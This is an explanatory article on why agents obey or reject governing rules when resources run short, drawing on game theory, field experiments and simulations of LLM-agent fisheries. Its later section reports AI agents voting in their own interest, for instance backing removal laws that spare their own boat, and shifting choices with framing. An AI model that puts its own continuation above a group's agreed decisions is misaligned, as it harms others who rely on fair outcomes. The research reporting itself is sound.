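# When agents reject the systems that govern them, and when rival governing systems come into conflict

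## What it means for an agent to accept or reject a governing system

A governing system is a set of rules that shapes what a group of agents may do, together with some way of making, applying and changing those rules. States, fishing cooperatives, churches, stock exchanges and online platforms are all governing systems. Their agents may be people, firms or, increasingly, computer programs. When something the agents need runs short, or when each begins to gain by outdoing the others, they give up more by obeying, and some may stop. Their refusal can spread. Those who refuse can set up a second system or join an existing one, and the two systems then have to settle their competing claims or fight over them. Any of these steps can fail to happen, and the reasons are an important part of the subject.

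### Five boats on a shrinking lake

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) simulates a small fishery in which AI programs control the boats, though the numbers would work equally well for people. Five boats share a lake, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. The fish left after each round's catch double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity. When the capacity is 100 units, the boats can take 50 a round indefinitely, and they need only 35. In the harshest version, the capacity falls to 56, and the most they can take without shrinking the stock is 28, less than the 35 they need. A boat that catches too little lives off its savings and leaves the fishery for good when they run out.

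Now suppose the five skippers have a council that limits each boat to 5 units. The total catch is then 25, which protects the lake but leaves every boat 2 units short. If all five skippers ignore the limit and take 7, the stock drops from 56 to 42 to 14, and the third round empties the lake. If only one ignores it, the total is 27 and the lake is unharmed. If a second does too, the total is 29, one unit more than the lake can sustain, and the fish run out in the fifth round.

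The council, its limit and the vote by which the skippers can change that limit make up a governing system. The limit is one of its rules. A sanction is a penalty or reward attached to breaking or following a rule, such as a fine for landing too much. The lake is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone in the group can draw on and that overuse destroys. Scarcity means a supply too small to meet what the agents need or demand, which here begins when the yield falls below 35. Competition exists wherever an agent's payoff depends on doing better than others, whether or not anything is scarce. A prize for the biggest catch would create competition even on the full lake, where there is enough for everyone. Scarcity can also exist without competition, for example if five siblings divide a short supply and none of them minds who gets the most.

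In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) separates regimentation, which makes a breach impossible, from enforcement, which detects a breach and punishes it. If a skipper may catch at most 5 units of fish, a net too small to hold more would be regimentation, and a fine for exceeding the limit would be enforcement. Ghoroghi points out that sanctions work only on agents who want something the institution controls. A skipper who has already decided to give up fishing has little reason to fear losing her licence. The distinction matters for studying obedience, because we learn little about a skipper's loyalty from her keeping to the limit if her net can't hold more.

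### Five responses to an unwelcome rule

A skipper who dislikes the limit can obey it and grumble. She can propose a different one at the next meeting, following the council's procedure for changing its rules. She can land 5 units openly and 2 more secretly after dark. She can sell up and move to another lake. Or she can tell the council that it has no right to limit anyone's catch, and perhaps found another council with the skippers who agree.

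The night fisher and the open refuser do the same damage to the stock, but only the open refuser disputes the limit itself. The night fisher hides her catch and expects the others to uphold the limit. She may well want them to, since her extra fish depend on their restraint. If the open refuser founds a council that claims the same water, and neither council accepts the other's claim, the lake has rival governing systems. The old council might then offer the breakaway skippers a larger share to disband. They could prefer that share to a fight and still turn it down, because once they have disbanded nothing stops the old council from cutting it again. This is a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach an agreement because one of them cannot bind itself to keep its promise later.

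The usual names for two of these responses come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what members do when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Exit is leaving, for another system or for none. Voice is trying to change the system from within, by anything from a mild complaint to a riot. Those in charge can learn what is wrong from voice, but only that something is wrong from exit. Hirschman expected that easy exit would mean less voice. In his example, when a state school declines, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. The school loses the people best able to explain what went wrong, and it has no financial reason to find out. Loyalty makes members slower to leave, which gives voice time to work.

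The trade-off between exit and voice does not always hold. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving helped prompt those who wanted to stay to protest in the streets, as Hirschman later acknowledged. The political theorist Brian Barry had already objected in 1974 that members need not choose between exit and voice, and that loyalty was an ad hoc addition that Hirschman could use to explain almost any outcome.

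An agent rejects a governing system when it stops treating the system's rules as binding. Leaving the system (exit) or arguing for change (voice) does not by itself amount to rejection. A skipper who resigns from a fishing council as its rules allow has not rejected it, nor has one who argues for a higher catch limit while keeping to the current one. But a province that secedes in violation of the country's constitution both exits and rejects the system, and a protester who withholds the tax she is protesting combines voice with rejection.

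### Why agents obey

There are three generic reasons for following a rule, according to Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999): fear of punishment, a belief that the rule serves one's own interest, and a feeling that the rule is legitimate and deserves obedience. The first two can go together as a single account based on interest, since Hurd grants that wherever threats are involved they follow the same logic. The agent compares what it would gain by a breach with what the punishment would cost, allowing for the chance of escaping it. If *b* is the gain, *s* the size of the penalty and *p* the probability of incurring it, a risk-neutral agent breaks the rule when

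*b* > *p* × *s*.

The skipper would gain two extra units of fish by going out at night, with a one-in-ten chance of a fine worth 15 units. The expected fine is 1.5 units, less than her gain, so she goes. If the council doubles its patrols, the expected fine rises to 3 units and she stays at home. A fuller calculation would include what she gains from the rule itself, such as a lake that still has fish in it next year.

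On the other account, she obeys because she thinks the council is entitled to her obedience. Legitimacy is the part of this acceptance that reward and punishment don't explain. Hurd treats it as a particular actor's belief, which may come from a rule's content, the procedure that produced it or the body that issued it. A council can be legitimate in this sense without being just. Philosophers often use the word differently, for a standard that an authority meets or fails to meet regardless of what its subjects believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes the two uses and traces the first, descriptive one to the sociologist Max Weber. In Weber's view, people have faith in an order because it is old, because they believe in its rulers or because they trust its legality, and this faith produces steadier conduct than self-interest or habit does.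 Of the two senses, the descriptive one helps to explain what agents do.

Accepting an authority involves more than agreeing with it. On the philosopher Joseph Raz's account, an authority claims to give its subjects reasons that replace some of their other reasons, rather than simply adding to them. A skipper who accepts the council in this way does not ask each evening whether two more units are worth the risk, because the council has already set the number at 5. Her neighbour, who obeys out of self-interest, reconsiders every time the fine or the price of fish changes.

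An observer on the quay can't tell the two skippers apart, since both land 5 units. *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler, 2009) distinguishes value-based legitimacy, a felt obligation or willingness to obey, from behavioural legitimacy, the actual compliance that should follow from it. To measure the felt obligation, the study had to rely on what people said, using interviews with 23,151 respondents in 18 African countries about their willingness to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department. Tyler's earlier book *Why People Obey the Law* adds that personal morality can also produce compliance. A skipper who thinks it wrong to empty a lake may leave the fish alone whatever any council decides, so she can comply perfectly without accepting the council's authority at all.

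The accounts predict different levels of compliance when enforcement lapses. If people obey out of fear, Hurd expects large spending on surveillance and poor compliance whenever enforcers aren't watching. Compliance should outlast a brief lapse in enforcement if people obey because they consider the system legitimate. This test is imperfect, because a strong conviction about what is legitimate can also lead people to break a law that conflicts with it. Experiments allow more control. *The Behavioral Implications of Individual Legitimacy Judgments*, for instance, reports experiments that vary normative concern through the wording of a choice and instrumental concern through incentives.

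Outside the laboratory, explaining obedience by legitimacy risks being circular. The legal scholar Alan Hyde warned in 1983 that legitimacy can become a name for whatever obedience fear, expediency and habit don't explain. A definition that begins "beyond what reward and punishment explain" is open to that objection. The best reply is to look for separate evidence that agents believe the system is legitimate, and to be suspicious of any explanation by legitimacy that lacks such evidence.

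### When the agent is a language model

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions over many steps. The model is trained on a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. At each step, surrounding software describes the situation in words, such as the state of the lake and the council's limit, and the model writes a reply. The software converts the reply into an action, such as a catch of 5 units, carries it out, and describes the result to the model. A rule reaches the agent either as a sentence in its input or as code that limits the effects its replies can have.

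This differs from older automation. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of trading algorithms, which rigidly execute a strategy that a firm has written, so any society they form is really one of firms. Lee and colleagues set four conditions for a society of agents. The agents must reason and act for themselves, have objectives they can pursue even against the platform's own, share rules, and form a large population in sustained contact. Agents that meet the first two conditions can comply with the platform's aims, ignore them or undermine them. Three programs that plan, write and review the same piece of code do not qualify, because none has a purpose of its own. Lee and colleagues think no existing system meets all four conditions. Experiments with five AI fishers are therefore evidence about small groups in artificial settings.

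An LLM agent that takes 7 units when the limit is 5 may be pursuing a goal, such as keeping its own account above zero, and have worked out that breaking the limit serves that goal. It may be imitating human stories, since its training text contains many accounts of mutinies, tax revolts and food riots, and a prompt about starving fishers and a stern council could easily lead it to produce a similar story. It may be reacting to a phrase in its instructions that the experimenter hardly noticed writing, or it may have made an arithmetic mistake.

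These explanations lead to different predictions, at least in principle. An agent that breaks the rule to reach a goal should keep breaking it when the experimenter rewords the scenario, and should stop when doing so no longer helps it reach the goal. If the agent is following a familiar plot, replacing the fish and the council with tokens and a quota ought to change its behaviour even though the numbers stay the same. An incompetent agent will make mistakes that gain it nothing.

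In Rehm's experiments, a single sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from the fishery from 2.5% to 91%. Voting oneself out of a group differs from breaking its rules, but if one sentence can change an agent's choice that much when its own survival is at stake, a single observed breach of a catch limit is weak evidence of a settled disposition.

### A behavioural test

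Motives are hard to see in people and harder to see in programs, so the test for rejection has to be based on conduct. An agent rejects a rule if it knows the rule and can follow it, but acts against it or denies that it is binding.

The knowledge requirement excludes a skipper who never heard about the new limit and a program whose input omitted it. An experimenter can check that a program knows the rule by having it state the rule before it acts. The ability requirement excludes violations caused by a broken engine or an arithmetic mistake, but not those caused by hunger. A skipper who will go out of business if she lands only 5 units a round can still keep to that limit, so if she takes 7, she has rejected it.

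An agent's words and actions are both evidence of whether it rejects a rule. If a program makes a defiant speech to the council and then lands only the 5 units it is allowed, it has rejected the rule in words but still followed it. Because the program can produce text so easily, its catch is probably the better guide.

The night fisher is an awkward case because she passes the test, yet she may feel guilty and believe that the limit binds her. She has rejected one rule on one night, which does not show that she disputes the council's right to make rules. Much rule-breaking, by people and by programs, is like hers.

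### Two standard games

Researchers often study these choices in two simple games. One is the common-pool resource game, in which players take from a shared stock that dwindles if they take too much. Rehm's lake extends a version built for LLM agents, the Governance of the Commons Simulation (GovSim), which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes GovSim as a game in which agents play fishermen who alternate between choosing their catches simultaneously and talking freely. It lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock collapses. The scores measure how long the resource survives, how much the group gains, how unequally the gains are divided and how far the players overuse the stock.

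In a public goods game, players give instead of taking. In a typical version, four players get 20 tokens each and privately decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. Each token in the pot therefore returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. Players are tempted to keep their tokens because one who keeps all 20 while the other three give everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24. Some versions add a stage in which players can pay to fine one another.

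The lake is a more natural setting for scarcity than the pot. Fish that one boat takes are gone for the others, and each round's catch determines how much is left to share in the next. In a standard public goods game, players get new tokens every round.

In their basic form, however, neither game has a governing system. No one has set a catch limit or a minimum contribution, so a player who empties the lake or keeps every token may be greedy or short-sighted but has not rejected a rule. The games provide evidence about rejection only when the experimenter or the players add a rule that a player can break.

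## Why shortage makes rules harder to keep

A catch limit can hold without fines or patrols if each skipper expects that breaking it will lead the others to break it too, and that she will then lose future seasons of decent fishing. Shortage can weaken this reason to obey, because a skipper who may be bankrupt by spring has little use for next year's fish. Shortage can also strengthen it, and experiments on people have found both effects.

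### What obedience is worth

Suppose two skippers fish the same lake every season and agree on a catch limit. Each season, each earns *R* if both keep to the limit and a smaller amount, *P*, if both ignore it. A skipper who cheats while the other complies earns *T*, the largest of the three. Each keeps to the limit until somebody breaks it, then ignores it for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. Each also weights the future by a fraction *δ*, so a payoff next season is worth *δ* times the same payoff today.

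A skipper who always complies earns *R* now, *δR* next season, *δ*²*R* the season after, and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *δ*). If she cheats, she earns *T* once and *P* in every later season, for a total of *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Complying is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*),

and multiplying both sides by (1 − *δ*) and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

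With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A skipper whose weight on the future is 0.9 gets 30 from complying and 14 from cheating, so she complies. Suppose her business is now failing and has only an even chance of surviving each season. Next season's profit is worth something to her only if she is still fishing, so her effective weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Complying is now worth 5.45 and cheating 5.82, so she cheats, although her patience, the limit and the price of fish haven't changed. With these payoffs, she switches once the business's chance of surviving each season drops below about 56%.

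Above the threshold, obedience can last but isn't guaranteed. If each skipper expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, however much they care about the future. The calculation also assumes that cheating is visible and that nobody knows when the fishing will end. If both skippers know that the lake will close after the fifth season, they will cheat in that season because they have no later season to protect. Since they will cheat in the fifth season whatever happens in the fourth, they have no reason to obey in the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier season.

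### Why shortage can also strengthen a rule

A shortage usually changes the payoffs as well as the chance of survival, and the threshold changes with them. The table shows the effect on a skipper whose effective weight has already fallen to 0.45.

| Effect of the shortage on payoffs | *T* | *R* | *P* | Threshold | Skipper with weight 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | cheats |
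| A tighter limit leaves compliers with less | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | cheats |
| Every payoff halves | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | cheats |
| There is little extra to take | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | complies |
| Mutual cheating leaves nothing | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | complies |

Shortage makes a rule harder to keep when it reduces the reward for complying but not the reward for cheating, as a tighter catch limit often does. If all the payoffs shrink in proportion, the threshold stays the same. Shortage can also discourage cheating, because a cheat may find little extra to catch in a nearly empty lake, and everyone has more to lose by causing a collapse when it would be ruinous.

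A skipper's choice can also affect her own chance of survival, so whether she complies depends a lot on whether the rule keeps the boats that follow it in business. Suppose she has a 50% chance of lasting each season while the limit holds, but only a 20% chance once it has collapsed and the boats are emptying the lake. Complying is still worth 5.45, but cheating is now worth only 5.22, so she complies. Survival can also favor cheating. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, a limit of 5 units leaves every boat 2 units short of what it needs, so a skipper who obeys uses up her savings, while one who cheats can last longer. If cheating raised her chance of lasting each season from 50% to 60%, it would be worth 6.17, more than complying.

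### Slow decline, sudden shock and a shortfall that no rule can cover

The speed of a shortage also matters. On Rehm's lake, the largest catch the stock can sustain is half the lake's capacity. If the capacity falls from 100 units by 2 a year, it will take fifteen years for that catch to fall to the 35 units the five boats need, so the council has plenty of time to lower its limit by its own procedure. But a slow decline is dangerous because the skippers can see the end coming, and each year they have fewer years of fishing left to protect.

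A sudden shock gives the council no such time, but a brief one should weaken a rule less than lasting insecurity does, provided that people believe it will end. In the example above, a skipper who cheats gains 2 units at once and loses 2 in every later season, which at a weight of 0.9 comes to 18. Suppose she has only an even chance of surviving one terrible season, after which life returns to normal. Her expected loss from cheating is then 9, still far more than the gain. If she faces the same odds every season, the loss falls to about 1.6 and she cheats. The argument fails if she needs the extra fish to survive the season, because they are then worth much more to her than 2.

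Some shortages are too severe for any rule to solve. When Rehm's lake is at its smallest, it can support four boats but not five. Under any limit that protects the stock, either everyone draws down their savings or one boat stops fishing. The skipper of that boat has no future in the fishery to protect, so she has no self-interested reason to comply. In 1972, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described something similar among the Ik of Uganda, writing that mutual help had broken down during a severe famine. The linguist Bernd Heine, who later worked with the Ik, disputed much of his account. Experimenters can't starve their participants, so the experiments below cover only shortages that people can live through.

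### Poverty and private honesty

People who need money may become more willing to break rules. Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier (2020), in *Poverty Negates the Impact of Social Norms on Cheating*, tested this on 568 rice farmers in north-east Thailand, who harvest once a year. They visited 24 villages in September 2017, before the harvest, and another 24 in December, after it. Household income was 73% lower in the month before the harvest than in the month after.

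Each farmer drew a slip numbered from 1 to 10 out of an envelope, looked at it in private, put it back and reported the number. The experimenters paid 10 baht times the number reported. They couldn't tell whether any individual lied, but honest reports would average 5.5, so they could measure how much the group lied by how far its average exceeded that. The farmers reported 6.61 on average before the harvest, when they were poorer, and 6.64 after it, so poverty made no difference to how much they cheated.

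Nobody could detect a lie, so fear of punishment can't explain why the farmers did not all claim a 10. A lie also couldn't end anyone's future cooperation, so the calculation in the skippers' game doesn't apply. The result suggests that people's private reluctance to lie doesn't disappear as soon as they are short of money. Boonmanunt and colleagues cite an independent experiment by Aksoy and Palma (2019), which found the same with coffee farmers in Guatemala before and during their harvest. They also cite a contrary result from Sharma and colleagues (2014), who made students and online workers in the West feel deprived just before a similar game and saw more cheating. That shortage was artificial and fresh in the participants' minds, whereas the farmers went through theirs every year.

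Boonmanunt and colleagues also told some of the farmers, truthfully, that most farmers in the province thought it unacceptable to cheat for one's own benefit. After the harvest, this reminder lowered the average report from 6.64 to 5.96, close to the average that honest reports would give. Before the harvest, the average fell only from 6.61 to 6.31, which could easily be chance. They conclude that poverty cancels the effect of the reminder, either because money worries use up people's attention or because poor farmers can't afford to act on it.

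The data support this less firmly than the title suggests. An effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even if it is the same size in both. Here the reductions are 0.68 and 0.30, a gap of 0.38. The standard deviations in the paper imply a standard error of about 0.47 on that gap, so a gap that size would often arise by chance. The journal version's title is a question, *Does poverty negate the impact of social norms on cheating?*, which is closer to what the experiment can support.

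### Spite among herders

Shortage might affect how people treat their neighbours more than it affects their private honesty. *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) studies 120 livestock herders in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land yields 400 to 800 kilograms of plant growth per hectare, and half where it yields less than 100. The difference comes from the soil, so the herders' own behaviour is unlikely to have caused the shortage. All of them were Nama, spoke the same language and grazed their animals on shared land.

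Among the herders, scarcity went with more spite but no less cooperation. The three researchers paired them anonymously and gave each 10 Namibian dollars. Each could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of the partner's. Destroying brought no gain, and because each pair played only once, it could not affect later play. In the poorer area 40% of the herders paid to destroy, compared with 23.3% in the richer one. *Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014) reports this result. The same people also played a public goods game in groups of three. They contributed an average of 4.73 of their 10 dollars in the poorer area and 4.45 in the richer one, a difference well within chance.

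Herders in the poorer area were readier to destroy than those in the richer area, whether or not they expected their partner to do so. Greater mistrust doesn't seem to explain this, because mistrust was about equally common in both places. Prediger and colleagues asked each herder whether the partner would destroy, and the percentages they report imply that about 15 herders in the poorer area and 16 in the richer area expected it. Of these, 93% in the poorer area destroyed too, against 69% in the richer area. Among those who expected no harm, 22% destroyed in the poorer area and 7% in the richer area, but these percentages represent only ten people and three.

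The main comparison is fragile as well. The researchers' one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.04, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08. They compared only two areas, which may differ in ways that nobody measured. Jeon and Mago (2026) show in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such experiments, that results also depend on how the destruction game is staged. In another Namibian study they describe, by Vorlaufer (2019), destruction ranged from 15.8% when participants had to tell the experimenter their choice in person to 29.8% under one form of anonymity. That spread is nearly as large as the gap between the herders' two areas. Müller and colleagues (2022) cut destruction almost to zero by presenting the money as the group's common property.

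Another study offers some support. Jeon and Mago report that Saleh (2020) found more destruction among Syrian refugees living in camp districts with fewer facilities, especially towards people from other districts. But neither Saleh's game nor the herders' had a rule against destroying, so the results show how people under scarcity feel towards their neighbours and are little direct evidence of whether they keep rules.

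### Forest users who moved the limit

A more direct test needs a shared resource and some standard for how much people should take. Suri, Börner and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *When Needs Change Norms*, with 162 farmers, all male heads of household, near a forest in south-west Ethiopia. The farmers played in groups of three, and each group had a forest of 100 trees. In each of five rounds, every farmer privately chose how many trees to cut, from 0 to 7. The forest then regrew by 10%, so a group could keep it full by cutting 9 trees a round, or 3 each. At the end, the group shared the value of the trees still standing. In the last round, cutting one more tree earned the farmer about 0.53 points more than leaving it, but reduced the group's total earnings by 2.4 points.

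Purely selfish players would cut all they could, 21 trees a round, and leave 17 standing. The farmers cut far fewer, although they knew that the game would end after five rounds. Half of the groups were not reminded of the local norm, and they cut about 9.6 trees a round and had 92 left at the end. The researchers reminded the other half by playing a recording of neighbours who said that nobody should take more than can regrow, and by asking each farmer the most a member should take. These groups cut about 7 trees a round and ended with a nearly full forest.

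Every group then played again with a fresh forest and without the outside income that had covered its living costs. Losing this income did not make an extra tree more profitable, because the loss was the same however many trees a farmer cut. Each group still cut about two more trees per round, with or without the reminder.

Suri and colleagues conclude that the norm does not improve cooperation during a shock, but their estimates suggest that it still limited cutting. After the shock, the groups with the reminder cut about 9.1 trees a round, barely more than the forest could replace, while the groups without it cut about 11.7. The norm seems to have reduced cutting by as much after the shock as before it. It did not protect the forest completely because need increased the harvest in both sets of groups.

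The farmers' norm loosened after the shock. Before it, they said that a member should take at most 2.64 trees on average, and after it they said 3.54. If all three members took that much, the forest would shrink. Yet they exceeded their own stated maximum about as often as before, in roughly a quarter to a third of their decisions. Most of them had quietly agreed on a looser standard, which does not count as rejection under the definition used here. An observer who counted only felled trees would have mistaken this for more disobedience. The change may have causes other than need, since the shock always came in the second game, when the farmers were more experienced and perhaps more tired.

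Another Ethiopian forest experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas*, Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau (2015) varied how many trees the forest started with and found that people cooperated less when trees were scarce. When there were more trees at the start, people seemed more likely to get into the habit of showing restraint in response to others' restraint. This fits the skippers' game, in which obedience depends on both sides expecting it to continue.

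Other experiments had mixed results on whether shortage, or the threat of it, weakens restraint. Prediger and colleagues cite one by Osés-Eraso and Viladrich-Grau (2007), in which students took less from a common pool when it was scarce, and one by Blanco and colleagues (2012), in which water users in Colombia became less cooperative after severe shortages. Suri and colleagues mention two fishery games in which the threat of a shock increased restraint. In one, by Schill and Rocha (2023), the shock depended on whether the players let the stock fall below an uncertain level, so restraint made disaster less likely, as it does for the skipper whose own cheating would wipe out the lake's fish. In the other, by Finkbeiner and colleagues (2018), the players could talk to each other, which Suri and colleagues did not allow.

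### Rules made for dry years

All these games last an hour or two, and in most of them the players have little power to change the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had that power and had used it for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, and proposed eight design principles to describe those that lasted:

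1. It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who take more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors who are users themselves, or answer to the users, watch the resource and how people use it.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record.
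6. Users have cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
8. In larger systems, small bodies operate inside bigger ones.

One of her cases is the irrigated land around Valencia in Spain, where rainfall is unreliable and farmers have shared the river for centuries. When there is plenty of water, they take what they want. When it runs low, the farmers on a canal take turns in a fixed order, and each may use as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. In a severe drought, the crops that need water most get priority, and the canal's officers increasingly decide how long each farmer's turn lasts.

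Farmers in Valencia can survive a drought without breaking the rules, because the community has agreed in advance how to share the water that is left. It goes first to the crops closest to failing, so the farmers with the strongest motive to steal have less need to. The next farmer in line is waiting for his turn, so he will notice if his neighbour goes past his. The Ethiopian farmers also adjusted their standard to hard times, but each did so without consulting the others, and they settled on a level of use that the forest could not sustain.

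Small penalties also help. In the skippers' game, a single breach ends cooperation for good. That threat is a powerful deterrent while everyone is solvent, but in a bad year somebody will probably be desperate enough to cheat, and the rule would then be lost for everyone. If the penalty is a modest fine instead, a farmer who steals water in a desperate week can pay it and go back to taking his turn.

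Two decades later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had tested the principles, explicitly or implicitly. They found good support for them and suggested splitting principles 1, 2 and 4 in two, for example by separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource. This kind of evidence can't easily establish cause, because a community whose members already trust each other may find it easier both to adopt such rules and to survive a drought. Testing the principles in general also doesn't show how much each one matters in a shortage.

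## What AI agents do with their rules when resources run short

The Ethiopian farmers could not change the rules of their game, and the irrigators of Valencia developed theirs over generations. AI agents can write, test and vote on a law within one round of a simulation, so a researcher can put the same group through the same shortage many times and observe how it responds.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models manage a shared fishery, pasture or river in GovSim, a simulation where agents could talk but could not pass binding laws. The resource lasted the full twelve months in only 2 of the 45 model-resource combinations.

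### Five boats that write their own laws

Rehm let the agents in the fishery pass laws. Five agents, all running on the same model, start with no savings and fish for up to twelve rounds. After each catch they discuss the state of the lake, and any of them may propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law can set catch limits and penalties, move fish between the boats' accounts and a common treasury, or remove a boat from the fishery. The software tests the law on a copy of the lake and shows the agent that proposed it what would change. All the agents then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects before they vote. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

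All three versions of the lake start with a capacity of 100 units, and in two of them it falls by up to 15 units a round, to 65 or 56. Rehm ran eight models five times each on every lake, with and without the power to make laws. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini. The last two columns of the table give the share of the 40 groups that lasted twelve rounds without any boat starving. A boat that the others vote out does not count as starving.

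| Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five boats need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the full lake, laws seem to help, but the difference could be due to chance. Nine more groups succeeded with laws than without, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which emptied the lake every time when it had no laws, accounted for four of the nine. If laws made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a large gap by chance, and the standard correction for this raises the figure to 21.1%.

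On the middle lake, all five boats can survive, but almost no group managed it. The sustainable catch over twelve rounds is 420 units, exactly what the boats need, so they have to save the surplus from the early rounds and waste nothing.

On the smallest lake, a catch of 28 units per round supports four boats, which need 7 units each, but not five. If five boats split the catch equally, each gets 5.6 units, and all the boats without savings go out of business in the same round. Emptying the lake in the last round doesn't make up the shortfall. If the lake stays at this size for twelve rounds, it yields at most 28 units in each of the first eleven and 56 in the last, for a total of 364. Four boats need 336 and five need 420, so either one boat leaves or the group finds fish somewhere else.

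### A reserve, longer reasoning or a single ruler

Rehm tried three changes on the smallest lake. One put 100 units of fish in the treasury at the start. The lake yields 7 fewer units a round than five boats need, so the reserve could cover the gap for fourteen rounds, longer than the game lasts. Nobody has to leave, but the agents must pass a law to distribute the fish. Eleven of the 40 groups (27.5%) avoided starvation, and ten of them kept all five boats. All eleven ran on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Mistral Large 3.

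The other 29 groups failed even though they had a reserve they could have used to avoid the problem without hardship. Groups with a reserve took more than the lake could sustain in 57% of rounds, about as often as groups without one. Part of the failure on this lake therefore looks like poor management, which would have caused many groups to fail even if nobody had faced a hard choice.

Letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but here all eleven successes came from shrinking the fleet, often by more than necessary. The lakes that still had boats after twelve rounds had about two each, though they might have supported four. The two GPT models proposed no removal laws on this lake until they were given the extra reasoning, when they proposed 44 and passed 34. But Qwen 3.5 Flash did worse with the extra reasoning, keeping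 its fishery going for an average of only 2.8 rounds instead of 10.4.

The third change let a single agent enact any valid law without a vote. Every removal law then passed, but only 6 of 40 groups (15.0%) avoided starvation, and that improvement could be due to chance. These rulers enacted slightly fewer laws per run than majorities did, so the result may reflect the smaller number of laws as much as rule by a single agent.

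### How the agents voted on removal

Under ordinary voting, the agents often proposed removing someone but almost never did. They proposed 2,171 laws across the three lakes. About one in six would have removed a boat named on the ballot, and 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35.4% of catch limits.

Self-interest explains some of this. The agents nearly always wrote removal laws in general terms, such as a rule that the newest boats must go, and learned from a trial run which boat the law would remove. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws they had written 85% of the time when the trial run picked another boat and 3% of the time when it picked their own.

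Other refusals were probably sensible. The smallest lake starts with one boat too many, but 91 of the 118 proposed laws that named specific targets there would have removed at least two. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four of the five boats, including its proposer's, and three of the four agents it targeted voted for it. No other group with ordinary voting avoided starvation on the smallest lake, so the 2.5% in the table refers to this one group, which had one boat left.

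To see what the voters objected to, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put edited versions of it to a new vote. The law suspends any boat that can't reach 7 units once the stock has fallen to a set level. When that level was high enough for the law to apply immediately and the ballot named the boat that would be suspended, 8.3% of votes were in favour. Another version set the level at 10 units, so the law would apply later if at all. Its ballot named no boat, and 54.7% of votes were in favour.

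Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes on the deferred law, so they had not overlooked it. Adding a line that named the future victim cut support to 32.6%, almost entirely because agents stopped voting for their own removal; support changed little when the line named another boat.

Rehm concludes that what these groups enact depends more on how the choice is presented than on their ethical beliefs. That may be too strong, because the deferred law is also milder. It removes nobody unless the stock falls to 10 units, and a voter may reasonably hope it never does. Across all the live runs, agents enacted 66 removal laws that had removed nobody in trial runs, and only 24 of those were in live runs where a boat was later removed. People also find it easier to agree before a crisis on who will give way, as the irrigators of Valencia did.

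On a shrinking lake, all seven groups that first removed a boat in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted early may have been in better shape to begin with.

### Failing to adapt without rebelling

An agent that votes against a law is using the system's own procedure, and it goes on living under whatever laws the group passes, so it has not rejected the system. On the smallest lake, the agents mostly failed to change their rules in time, but they could all have obeyed every law in force until the last boat went out of business.

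The fishery is also a poor test of whether agents will rebel against their rules. By default, the software takes back any catch above a boat's legal limit, so an agent gains nothing by exceeding it.

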